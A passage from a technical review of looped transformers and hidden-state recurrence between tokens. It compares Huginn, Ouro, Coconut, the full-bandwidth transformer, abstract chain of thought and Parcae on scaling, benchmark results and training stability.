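The estimate of "roughly half" comes from a block that runs four times, which uses as much compute as four separate blocks but gives the benefit of 1.9. Each additional run tends to help less. The second run adds the benefit of 0.4 of a block, while the fifth through eighth add less than 0.2 each on average. At eight runs, the block gives only about a third of the benefit of eight separate blocks.

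A model with one billion weights in 20 equal layers, or 50 million per layer, shows how the law works. The looped version with four runs stores eight layers, or 400 million weights, and a small extra matrix brings this to about 410 million. Four of the eight layers run once and count in full, for 200 million. The other four run four times but count only 1.9 times, for about 380 million. The looped model therefore matches an ordinary model with about 580 million weights.

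In the basic setup, loops can't replace layers one for one, but they can replace some layers when storage is the limit. The extra loss is modest, since a gap of 0.06 means the looped model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average.

φ depends on the training method and the model's design. Training normally traces each error back through every loop to work out how to adjust the weights. To save computation, many developers trace it through only the last few loops, and Geiping and colleagues used the last eight for Huginn. When Schwethelm and colleagues traced it through only the last half of the loops, the saved computation allowed about 30% more training tokens, and the loss fell. But φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38, so each loop had become less useful. Hyperconnections, which carry two copies of the state from loop to loop and mix them with learned weights, raised φ to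 0.65. With them, the two-loop model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. However, the ordinary model didn't have hyperconnections and would probably have improved with them too.

How much a loop helps also varies with the task. The researchers estimated φ at 0.58 for questions that test stored facts and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The results for mathematical word problems and simple reasoning puzzles were too noisy to estimate φ. In their largest comparison, the looped model scored clearly lower on stored facts and about the same on the puzzles, but that was a single pair of runs.

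φ is the wrong measure of how much a model can compute without writing. Two layers run eight times allow as many sequential steps as sixteen separate layers, even if the looped model predicts text less well. Looping can therefore add more per-token depth than its effect on prediction suggests, if the problem lets the model repeat the same operation.

### Which layers to loop and what to feed them

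Huginn and Ouro differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which differences matter. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the Ouro design into the Huginn design one step at a time. All their looped models have 730 million weights in 28 layers, apply 112 layers per token and were trained on 336 billion tokens. The Ouro-style model runs all 28 layers four times. The Huginn-style model has 8 entry layers, 12 layers that run eight times and 8 exit layers.

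Moving the loop to the middle helped most with mathematics, raising the score on MATH500 from 20.8% to 32.8% and on GSM8K from 55.0% to 62.0%. It did little for stored knowledge. Huang and colleagues think the separate entry and exit layers let the repeated block specialise in refining the state.

Feeding the output of the entry layers back in at every loop raised scores by 6.6 points on a test of varied reasoning puzzles and by more than 4 points on both programming tests, but lowered them by 3.6 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GSM8K. Programming tasks have exact requirements, which should be easier to meet when the loop receives them again at every pass. In mathematics, the state may need to move away from the original question as the calculation advances, and the repeated input may pull it back. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but haven't tested it.

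Schwethelm and colleagues found repeated input far more important, as their looped model hardly learned without it. Its loss was 7.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,600 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 16 with repeated input. Huang and colleagues' model trained well without repeated input and was even better at mathematics. The two studies used different training methods and model sizes, so the need for repeated input seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

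Starting from random noise, as Huginn does, brought no consistent benefit over starting from the output of the entry layers. It raised scores on two of the ten tests by more than a point and lowered them on four. Huang and colleagues also tried keeping two states, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly, an idea from earlier models for solving puzzles. This lowered the score on MATH500 by 7 points without a clear gain elsewhere.

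The complete Huginn-style model beat the Ouro-style one on all ten tests. The table shows five of those tests, with two ordinary models for comparison. One has the same 28 stored layers and runs them once, and the other has 112 separate layers and about four times as many weights.

| Test (% correct) | 28 layers run once | Ouro-style | Huginn-style | 112 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
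| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 47.6 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 38.8 |

The Huginn-style model did better on all ten tests than an ordinary model with the same number of stored weights, but worse on all ten than an ordinary model with 112 separate layers, which does the same amount of arithmetic. Looping closed 90% of the gap between the two ordinary models on GSM8K and nearly all of it on DROP. It closed only 28% on TriviaQA, as one would expect if loops can't store facts. But it also closed only 42% on MATH500, so looping doesn't fully replace separate layers on every reasoning task.

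Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, which many large developers use. Each layer of these models has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The looped model stored 8 billion weights, a quarter as many as the ordinary model with 112 separate layers, and both did the same amount of arithmetic over 500 billion training tokens. The looped model came much closer to the ordinary one this time. It scored higher on GSM8K (83.6% to 80.8%) and DROP, tied on MATH500 and scored lower on the other seven tests. It still trailed by 8 points on TriviaQA.

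One likely reason is that the repeated layers can send a token to different experts in each loop, so the block's computation varies somewhat even though its weights stay the same. When the researchers forced the later loops to reuse the experts chosen in the first, accuracy fell on all six tests. This is the most encouraging published comparison for a developer of large models, but it rests on one training run per design, and Huang and colleagues say repeated runs are needed to show how much the scores vary by chance.

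### Adding loops to a model that already exists

Huginn and Ouro were both trained from random weights. A developer that already has a strong ordinary model could avoid most of that training by adding a loop to that model. For example, if a 100-layer model runs layers 31 to 70 twice, it applies 140 layers per token without storing any new layers.

McLeish and colleagues call their version of this retrofitted recurrence. They sort a trained model's layers into entry layers, a repeated block and exit layers, then continue training with the loop in place, gradually increasing the number of loops. Encode, Think, Decode, a method by Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, keeps the layers in order and trains the model to repeat a chosen block of middle layers. Both teams worked with small open models. Schwethelm and colleagues name both methods as candidates for their measurement but haven't yet estimated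 φ for either, so it isn't known whether a loop added later is as effective as one present from the start.

An operator can skip the extra training and run some middle layers of a finished model again. This could work to some extent because middle layers are largely interchangeable. If layers 31 to 70 are repeated, that suggests the output of layer 70 resembles what layer 31 usually receives. But layer 31 has only learned from the output of layer 30. Even Ouro, whose layers were trained to loop, did worse when they ran more than the four times used in training. More than a small gain would probably require further training.

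Zhu and colleagues used a related method to make the larger Ouro. After three trillion tokens of training, they copied the model's 24 layers to get 48 and continued training. They report that this went more smoothly than it usually does with ordinary transformers, because the layers had already learned to run several times in a row.

If developers can retrofit loops to a finished model, per-token depth could increase quickly, because they wouldn't have to wait for the next full pretraining run. A new release could have far more depth than the last one with the same number of weights.

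### How large the experiments are

The largest published results cover models that are small by the standards of frontier developers.

| Model | Weights stored | Layer applications per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 132 | 0.8 trillion |
| Ouro, larger version | 2.6 billion | 192 | 7.7 trillion |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, looped model trained on the most tokens | 0.46 billion | 20 | 0.047 trillion |
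| Huang and colleagues, standard layers | 0.73 billion | 112 | 0.34 trillion |
| Huang and colleagues, mixture of experts | 8 billion | 112 | 0.5 trillion |

Training computation is a better measure of the gap. Training takes about six operations each time a weight is used, so the larger Ouro, with 10.4 billion weight uses per token, took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations over its 7.7 trillion tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, some forty times as many. The largest run in the iso-depth study took 4 × 10²⁰, about 50,000 times fewer than GPT-4.

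The iso-depth law may hold beyond the range where the researchers tested it. They got similar values of φ from the smaller and the larger half of their budgets (0.44 and 0.49), and the gap between the looped and the ordinary model was about the same in a run with 20 times more computation than the rest. But their models had only 20 layer applications per token, and a frontier model has many more. Extra layers may help a deep model less than a shallow one, and the same could be true of extra loops. Huang and colleagues say that testing models with hundreds of billions of weights is beyond their budget. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, OpenAI has run such a test, but it hasn't published a comparison with an ordinary model of the same cost.

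## Passing hidden states from one token to the next

A looped transformer starts again at the first layer when it reads the next token, however often it repeated its layers on the last one, and only the token enters there. Several designs also pass a hidden state forward to the next token, or pass one forward in place of a token. They differ in how much text they still write, how much computation they can do without writing it out, and how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

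### Replacing written steps

Coconut, the method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024, needs no new parts in the network, because the final hidden state has as many numbers as a token embedding and can take its place. The difficulty lies in teaching the model what to put there. The training data consist of questions with step-by-step written solutions. The model first learns to write every step. In stage k of the training that follows, the researchers delete the first k written steps and insert k × c hidden steps, where c is the number of hidden steps that replace one written step. With c = 2, a three-step solution goes through these forms:

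- Start: question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 1: question, two hidden steps, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 2: question, four hidden steps, step 3, answer
- Stage 3: question, six hidden steps, answer

The training loss covers only the text that remains after the hidden steps, so a hidden step only has to make the rest of the solution easier to predict. It doesn't have to encode the written step it replaced.

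The table compares Coconut with a written chain and with three simpler methods, all trained from GPT-2. ProsQA is a logic test that Hao and colleagues built from statements of the form "every yumpus is a rempus". The model has to find a path through them to the answer, and many paths don't reach it.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
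| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, but nothing replaces the deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Same stages, but filler tokens replace the deleted steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On GSM8K math problems, the hidden states clearly help, since Coconut scores higher than both variants that went through the same stages without them. But it scores almost nine points lower than the written chain. Coconut used about 8 forward passes per problem and the written chain used 25, so Hao and colleagues also trained models that saved tokens by skipping early written steps. These models lost accuracy quickly, and Coconut did better at a similar length.

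Coconut's 20-point lead on ProsQA is weak evidence for the value of passing hidden states, because a version that used filler tokens instead did almost as well. Nearly all of the gain comes from gradually deleting the written reasoning steps during training. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be the model's main limit on the logic tests.

They also looked at what the hidden steps contain by making the model switch to text early. In one ProsQA problem, after one hidden step, the model spread its probability over four possible next concepts, with 0.33 on the most likely one. After a second, it put 0.87 on a concept from a different branch. This fits the idea that one hidden state can keep several options open, although the scores with filler tokens suggest that the model didn't need to pass such a state along to solve these problems.

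Coconut's experiments were small. On GSM8K, the model took six hidden steps, which required seven forward passes in a row. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, those passes add up to 84 layers, fewer than a 100-layer model applies in a single pass. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) later reproduced Coconut on Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B, open models with about one billion and four billion weights.

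### Keeping the text

Coconut needs written solutions to learn from, so it is hard to use in pre-training, where most documents contain none. The full-bandwidth transformer avoids this by writing a token at every step and passing its final hidden state along as well. The input to layer 1 at token t is

W^H h_{t−1} ⊙ σ(W^G e_t)

where h_{t−1} is the final hidden state at the previous token, e_t is the embedding of the new token, and W^H and W^G are learned matrices. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each number gets through. This adds less than 1% to the cost of a forward pass.

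The researchers trained models with 24 layers and one billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. To avoid processing the text one token at a time, they passed all the tokens through the model in parallel, two or three times, feeding the hidden states from each pass into the next. They did this only in the last quarter of training.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* compares these models with ordinary ones after instruction tuning both. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming tasks, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts works. Training compute is the number of tokens multiplied by the average number of runs through the model.

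| | Ordinary | Full-bandwidth | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 400 billion | 400 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training compute, in tokens processed | 400 billion | 600 billion | 1 trillion |
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH500 | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

The full-bandwidth model beat the ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens on three of the four tests, using about 60% as much pre-training compute. The result is promising, but the leads are small. On MATH500 the lead is seven problems out of 500, and on GSM8K it is three points, which could still be partly chance. The full-bandwidth model also read each prompt twice and used three runs per token throughout instruction tuning, though both add little to the total compute.

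A cleaner comparison uses the same weights with the hidden-state input switched on and off. When the model read the prompt only once, switching the input on raised the GSM8K score from 68.1% to 70.7% and the MATH500 score from 45.4% to 49.0%, with smaller gains on the programming tests. The input adds negligible arithmetic. Before instruction tuning, however, the hidden states did not consistently help on MATH500.

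In the model without instruction tuning, passing the hidden state often shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if part of the reasoning had moved into the hidden states. The effect was weaker after tuning. The researchers suspect that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, taught the model to write out every step again.

The design also addresses the problem that Mozer and colleagues describe, in which an ordinary model's lower layers process new words without access to conclusions from the upper layers. In a test on artificial sequences, the researchers tried to read facts about the start of a sequence from the hidden states at its end. When the last few tokens received the hidden-state input, the researchers could read these facts from the lower layers much more reliably than in an ordinary model.

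A related design, *T²MLR* (2026), adds a hidden state from a late middle layer to an early middle layer at the next token, so the loop excludes the first and last layers. Small networks trained to predict the next token did better with its intermediate hidden states than with those of an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights. According to *Full-bandwidth transformer*, there is no reason in principle to expect one way of returning the state to work better than another. Nobody has compared them at a large scale.

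### Tokens without human meaning

Models can also reason without readable text while still sampling tokens. *Thinking Without Words*, from IBM, adds 64 new tokens to an existing model's vocabulary and trains the model to write a short string of them before it answers, a method called abstract chain of thought. The new tokens start with random embeddings and have no assigned meaning. Each token carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits to the first layer of the next pass, far less than a hidden state. The model may write at most 128 of them per problem, for a total of at most 768 bits.

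Training begins with a question, a written solution, a random string of the new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the hidden states of the new tokens. The model then practises writing such strings from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good answers, as judged by another language model.

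The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Both versions went through reinforcement learning, and the token counts include the answer. GPQA-Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

| Test | Written chain | Abstract chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.6% (1,671 tokens) | 90.8% (144 tokens) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5% (1,382 tokens) | 50.5% (174 tokens) |
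| AIME 2025 | 25.6% (9,343 tokens) | 24.4% (3,438 tokens) |

On MATH500, the abstract chain keeps almost all of the accuracy with less than a tenth of the tokens. Shuffling the new tokens lowered accuracy by about eight points, so their order matters and the chain does more than give the model extra forward passes.

The AIME result is weaker than it looks. The model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so more than 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens must be ordinary text. It therefore did most of its reasoning on the hardest test in words. The written chain is also a weak baseline on this test, because *Thinking Without Words* tests Qwen3 with its long "thinking mode" turned off. With its reasoning written out in full, Qwen3-8B solved 67% of the same competition in the comparison by Ouro's developers. The abstract chain has matched short written reasoning, but it trails long written reasoning on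 this test by more than 40 points.

### Hidden steps between the words

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, asked whether extra computation helps more as additional layers or as additional hidden steps along the sequence. Their work at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison is separate from the comparison of looped designs by Huang, Shi and colleagues. Their model passes its final hidden state to the next token, as the full-bandwidth transformer does. It can also take K hidden steps, called thought tokens, after each word of the text:

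h_t⁽⁰⁾ = F(x_t, h_{t−1}⁽ᴷ⁾)

h_t⁽ʲ⁾ = F(h_t⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, h_t⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾) for j = 1 to K

F is one pass through all the layers. Its first argument is the input to layer 1, and its second is an extra input to the layers. The network first processes the embedding x_t of the newly read token to produce the state h_t⁽⁰⁾. It then runs again for each thought token, taking the latest state as input. The last state, h_t⁽ᴷ⁾, is used to predict the next token and is also an input to that token's computation.

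The researchers trained models with 16 and 20 layers and about one billion weights, and measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.014 means the better model assigns about 1% more probability to the correct next byte on average. The table compares models that run the same number of layers per token and used about the same training compute. The recurrent models need more computation per token during training, so they were trained on only about half as much text as the ordinary and looped models.

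| Model | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, twice as many layers | 0.769 | 0.717 |
| Looped, two loops | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| One thought token, no state passed to the next word | 0.797 | 0.733 |
| One thought token, state passed to the next word | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| State passed to the next word, twice as many layers | 0.780 | 0.712 |

Passing the state on helps, since removing only the link between tokens in a separate test raised the loss from 0.783 to 0.792. At the largest budget, the model with one thought token nearly equalled an ordinary model with almost twice as many weights. The recurrent model with twice as many layers overtook the ordinary one, although it had trained on half as much text. Its lead of 0.005 is small, but it suggests that recurrence across tokens can justify its extra training compute, at least in predicting text.

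Thought tokens recovered 83% of the benefit of doubling the recurrent model's layers at the smaller size and 95% at the larger, with 48% fewer weights. An abstract on Microsoft Research's website gives lower figures, 67% and 81%, apparently from an earlier version. The difference is probably due to the training method, since the newer version trains the model with a varying number of thought tokens, and the paper's results for a fixed number work out to the same 67% at the smaller size.

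As with Ouro's loops, using more steps than in training made results worse. A model trained with up to one thought token had a loss of 0.794 with none, 0.783 with one and 0.835 with four. Huang, He and colleagues ran no reasoning tests and leave open whether the results carry over to reasoning or to larger models.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a model with two halves. The first 48 layers read the text in the ordinary way and build a memory of it. The other 48 read that memory and carry their final output, along with their recent keys and values, from each token to the next, in both the prompt and the response. Only the second half adds to the unwritten path, so after t tokens the path is 48t layers long, while each token still takes 96 layer applications. Zhang calls this infinite depth because the path can grow with the sequence. The paper reports no evidence of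 a benefit, and Zhang writes that gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established".

### How long the unwritten path becomes

In a 100-layer model that has processed 1,000 tokens, the longest unwritten path is 100 layers for an ordinary transformer. It is 200 layers if the whole stack runs twice per token with separate KV cache entries for each loop, and 100,000 layers if the final hidden state enters layer 1 at the next token. At the second token, the model that passes on its hidden state has the same path length as the looped model.

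The looped model does more arithmetic over the 1,000 tokens, with 200,000 layer applications compared with 100,000 for the model that passes its state on. But its unwritten path is 500 times shorter, and it would have to run its whole stack 1,000 times per token to make the two paths equally long.

The table applies the same count to the other designs. It assumes that Zhang's model has two halves of 50 layers each and that the loop in the middle-layer design covers 60 of the 100 layers.

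| Design | What enters the next forward pass | Longest unwritten path after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | written token | 100 |
| Looped, whole stack run twice | written token | 200 |
| Abstract chain of thought, at its limit of 128 tokens | one of 64 tokens without human meaning | about 13,000 |
| Two halves, with recurrence in the second | written token and the second half's output | about 50,000 |
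| Middle-layer recurrence | written token and a middle-layer state | about 60,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | written token and the final hidden state | 100,000 |
| Coconut, if all 1,000 steps are hidden | final hidden state | 100,000 |
| One thought token after each written token | written token and the final hidden state | 200,000 |

*Full-bandwidth transformer* points out that its design widens the channel between passes without changing the total depth of decoding, since an ordinary written chain of thought links just as many layers. The design does change how much of that depth a reader can follow.

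These counts are upper limits, and the published models seem to use very little of the depth they allow. The full-bandwidth researchers took four solutions to competition problems, averaging about 420 tokens, which their model had written with the hidden-state input on. They then rebuilt the model's stored keys and values by running the whole text through it several times, processing all tokens in parallel. After three runs, the most likely next token matched the original at 99.88% of positions. Three runs through 24 layers give a path of only 72 layers, compared with a nominal path of about 10,000 over 420 tokens. If 72 layers reproduce almost everything the model computed, the rest of the hidden path contributed very little.

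The training method probably explains this. With three parallel runs, a hidden state can influence only the next two tokens through the hidden link, so the model is never trained on hidden calculations that continue over hundreds of tokens. Its reasoning examples also have all the steps written out. Reinforcement learning on long problems might teach a model to use more of the path, but nobody has published an experiment testing this at scale. Sheffield and colleagues' depth count covers the full path, even if the current weights hardly use it.

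### Whether hidden recurrence has beaten written reasoning

A fair comparison of recurrence across tokens with written reasoning would give both models the same training compute and the same compute per answer. It would train both with reinforcement learning, let the model that reasons in writing do so at full length, and test both on problems that are hard for current systems. No published result for any of these designs meets all of those conditions, so none shows recurrence across tokens beating written reasoning at equal compute on hard general tasks.

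Coconut does worse than written reasoning on mathematics, and its success in logic doesn't depend on hidden states. The abstract chain performs nearly as well as a short written chain with much less compute. Equal compute would allow it about eleven attempts at each MATH500 problem for every written one. Voting among those attempts might put it ahead, but *Thinking Without Words* doesn't test this. Huang, He and colleagues match compute most fairly, but they measured only text prediction.

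The full-bandwidth transformer provides the best evidence for recurrence. But its baseline is a model with one billion weights that solves under half of MATH500, while Qwen3-8B solves over 90%. The test also compares written reasoning plus hidden states with written reasoning alone, so it gives no support for dropping the text. It suggests that a developer could get slightly better answers from a model that still writes out its reasoning by also passing hidden states between tokens, with almost no extra computation per token.

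Passing hidden states between tokens hasn't been tested with reinforcement learning at scale, the method that has made long written reasoning so effective. With an ordinary model, the developer can take an answer from an older version and compute in one parallel run how likely the current version would be to write it. When hidden states pass between tokens, that probability depends on states the current version has never produced, and computing them exactly means replaying the answer token by token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* proposes either reusing the old version's states or estimating the new ones with a few parallel runs. The second method gave a close estimate of the probabilities in a small test, but the paper doesn't train a model with either.

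## Keeping repeated layers stable in training

A looped transformer feeds a block's output back into the same block, so if the block tends to enlarge or shrink the hidden state, the effect compounds with every pass. In the simplest model of a loop, the block multiplies the state by a fixed factor, the gain. Over 30 loops, a gain of 1.1 makes the state grow 17-fold, and a gain of 0.9 shrinks it to about 4% of its original size. Over 100 loops, the state grows nearly 14,000-fold or shrinks to 0.003%.

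The same happens to the gradient, the error signal used to adjust each weight in training. The gradient passes backward from the output through the loops, and each loop multiplies it by the same gain. After 30 loops it has either grown to 17 times its original size or shrunk to 4% of it. If it has shrunk, the first loops have hardly any influence on what the block learns.

The state can also grow out of control in a stack of 30 separate layers, but there one layer can shrink what another has enlarged, and training can adjust each layer separately. A loop applies the same layer 30 times, so any change to that layer compounds. Raising the shared gain from 1.10 to 1.11 makes the final state 31% larger, while raising the gain of a single layer in a stack by the same amount makes it 1% larger. A training step that is safe for the stack can therefore be far too large for the loop.

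Updates can also add up to a larger total when one layer is repeated than when separate layers are stacked. Each transformer layer adds an update to the state. If 100 separate layers each add an update of length 1 in unrelated directions, the updates partly cancel and their sum has a length of about 10, whereas one layer adding the same update 100 times produces a sum of length 100. Developers of deep stacks often divide each update by the square root of the number of layers. Dividing by 10 in this example reduces the first sum to a length of about 1, but the second only to 10. *On the Residual Scaling of Looped Transformers* analyses a simplified network and concludes that a loop needs division by the full number of passes. *DeepLoop* likewise finds that the scaling has to account for how often the model revisits a block as well as the number of layers.

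### Controlling the size of the state

Normalisation is the most common remedy. It rescales a vector to a standard length before or after a layer, so the state can't grow without limit. Huginn normalises around both parts of every layer, and Ouro also normalises the whole state at the end of each loop. Training can still fail if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a little too high.

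Most earlier looped mixture-of-experts models had stopped at two loops, so He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several other remedies in *Looping Beyond Twice*. They multiply every update by 0.5/(H√M), where H is the number of loops and M is the number of layers in the block. With nine loops and ten layers, each update shrinks to about 2% of its original size. In a test model with 350 million weights, the state exploded without this scaling and stayed under control with it. But because the formula contains H, the developer has to fix the number of loops before training.

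Scaling alone wasn't enough, because the state also drifted away from the question. He and colleagues therefore mix the token's embedding back in at the start of every loop. In the linear example, a state with a gain of 0.9 fades to 4% of its initial size in 30 loops, but adding an input of 1 in each loop makes it settle near 10. Removing this step from the nine-loop model raised its perplexity from 18.6 to 26.1. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. However, Huang and colleagues found that repeating the input can hurt performance in mathematics while improving it in programming.

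A third method limits the gain itself. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that pushes the block towards a fixed point, a state that further loops leave unchanged. It reports a trade-off between stability and effectiveness in earlier designs. That makes sense because a block that settles quickly has little left to do in later loops. For some problems, a fixed point is also the wrong goal. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells updated step by step by a rule, where the model has to keep moving to the next step. Repeated squaring is another such problem.

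### Parcae

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, give the most complete account of this instability. They write one loop as

h_{t+1} = Āh_t + B̄e + R̄(h_t, e)

where h_t is the state after t loops and e is the vector from the entry layers. Ā and B̄ are learned matrices that set how much of the old state and of e goes into the next loop, and R̄ is everything the transformer layers add. Without R̄, the loop behaves like the linear example. It stays bounded if the spectral radius of Ā, the gain in the direction that grows fastest over many loops, is below 1, and it explodes if the radius is above 1.

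Earlier designs didn't guarantee a radius below 1. Some add e to the state, which sets the radius at exactly 1. Huginn multiplies the state and e by a learned matrix, so the radius can take any value. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, the runs that diverged had learned a radius of 1 or more, and those that converged had kept it below 1.

Parcae's fix is to make Ā diagonal, which gives every number in the state its own gain, and to compute each gain as exp(−Δ · exp(w)), where w and the step size Δ are learned. When Δ is positive, each gain lies between 0 and 1. In tests at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001, Parcae trained successfully at all five. A Huginn-style model trained successfully only at the lowest two with extra normalisation, and only at the lowest without it.

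The analysis drops R̄, and with it the transformer layers that do most of the computation, so it can't prove that a model is stable. The fix was enough for models with 140 million, 370 million and 770 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, training looked healthy for about 150,000 steps, and then the state exploded and the loss spiked, even though the gain of Ā had stayed low throughout. The researchers traced the problem to a single entry layer, which had made e so large that the state jumped in the first loop. Normalising e before it entered the loop solved the problem. The smaller models had shown no sign of it, so stable training at one size may not carry over to a larger one.

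Parcae's perplexity was about 6% lower than that of Huginn-style models of the same size. Prairie and colleagues also compared it with ordinary transformers on Core, a combined score from a set of standard language tests. With 1.3 billion weights, Parcae scored 28.4 and the ordinary transformer 25.5. With 770 million weights, Parcae scored 25.1, nearly as much as the 1.3-billion-weight transformer. But Parcae ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so it did about 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary transformer of the same size. The 770-million-weight Parcae therefore did roughly twice as much arithmetic per token as the 1.3-billion-weight transformer.

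The scaling law describes how to split a fixed amount of training computation between loops and text when the number of weights is also fixed. The best number of loops grew in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.40, and the best number of training tokens in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.78. With ten times the computation, the best split has about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. The table compares models that followed this rule with models that ran the block once and used all the computation on more text.

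| Weights | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Best number of loops | Core score, looped | Core score, run once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140 million | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140 million | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140 million | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140 million | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370 million | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
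| 370 million | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Looping helped at the larger compute budgets, where the model was too small to gain much from more text. But a developer with more computation would also build a bigger model. At 64 × 10¹⁸ operations, the 370-million-weight model that ran its block once scored 18.1, while the 140-million-weight model with ten loops scored 16.2. This fits the iso-depth law, under which new layers outperform repeated ones when storage isn't a constraint.

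### Random loop counts, extra losses and shorter gradients

Other remedies change the training procedure instead of the block. Huginn's training draws one random loop count for the whole batch. Prairie and colleagues draw one for each sequence, which adds 1.8% to the training time. In a model with 350 million weights, this removed the loss spikes. It also lowered perplexity, mainly when the model ran few loops. Perplexity fell from 168 to 18 with one loop, but only from 10.2 to 10.1 with 16.

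Varying loop counts in training also requires one set of weights to work at every count. *dLoop* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once, trained with zero to three extra loops. The model solved 79.2% of GSM8K problems with two extra loops and 78.2% with three, although three was within the trained range. One possible reason is that training at different loop counts produces conflicting updates to the shared weights.

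Developers can also compute a loss after every loop, as Ouro's did during training. This gives the early loops an error signal that doesn't have to travel back through the later ones. Each extra loss requires another pass through the output matrix, though, and these losses don't stop the state from growing. The model normalises the state before predicting a token, so the loss doesn't depend on the state's length. Sharma and Vu showed this in models whose states reached lengths in the thousands, according to *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026).

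The last remedy is to send the gradient back through only some of the loops. He and colleagues compute a loss after every third loop and send its gradient back through only those three loops. At 12 loops, this cut memory from 19.3 to 12.6 gigabytes and training time from 26 to 13 hours. It also made training more stable. When a model with nine loops was trained with gradients through all of them, its loss fell only to about 4.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 80 for the correct token.

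The drawback is that the block learns from an incomplete gradient. Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured the missing part as a share of the full gradient. For Huginn with 32 loops, keeping only the last four loses 62% of the gradient, and keeping the last eight, as Geiping and colleagues did, loses 36%. The smallest Parcae model loses 44% and 20%, respectively. In both models, the signal shrinks by 10% to 20% per loop, much as in the linear example with a gain of 0.9. Most of the gradient therefore comes from the loops near the output, and adding more loops at the start changes little. With 64 loops, Huginn loses 39% if training keeps the last eight, compared with 36% for 32 loops.

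Ouro's signal grows on its way back instead, so keeping two of its four loops would lose 81% of the final output's gradient.

Cutting off most of the gradient doesn't necessarily make a model much worse. When Merin fine-tuned a Parcae model with 32 loops and kept the gradient through only the last one, the loss was about 0.04 higher than with the full gradient. Training the loop at all had improved the loss by 0.18. These were 600-step runs on finished models, and truncation may matter more when training starts from random weights. Prairie and colleagues trained small models from scratch with gradients through only four loops. Increasing the average number of loops from 8 to 32 then raised the loss slightly, from 2.453 to 2.458. With 20 loops, raising the number that carried a gradient from 4 to 12 lowered the loss from 2.500 to 2.474. They kept the gradient through half of the loops in their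 main runs. A loop that carries a gradient takes about three times as many operations as one that doesn't.

### More loops than in training

Ouro got worse when it ran more loops than it had in training, and most other models gain little or nothing from extra loops.

Parcae's loss after T loops follows

L(T) = L∞ + Z · exp(−zT)

where L∞, Z and z are constants for each model. The loss falls quickly at first and then levels off at L∞, which on average matched the loss at the trained number of loops to within 0.2%. A Parcae model trained with eight loops thus gains almost nothing from 16. The constant z is smaller for models trained with more loops, so these models also need more loops to reach a given quality.

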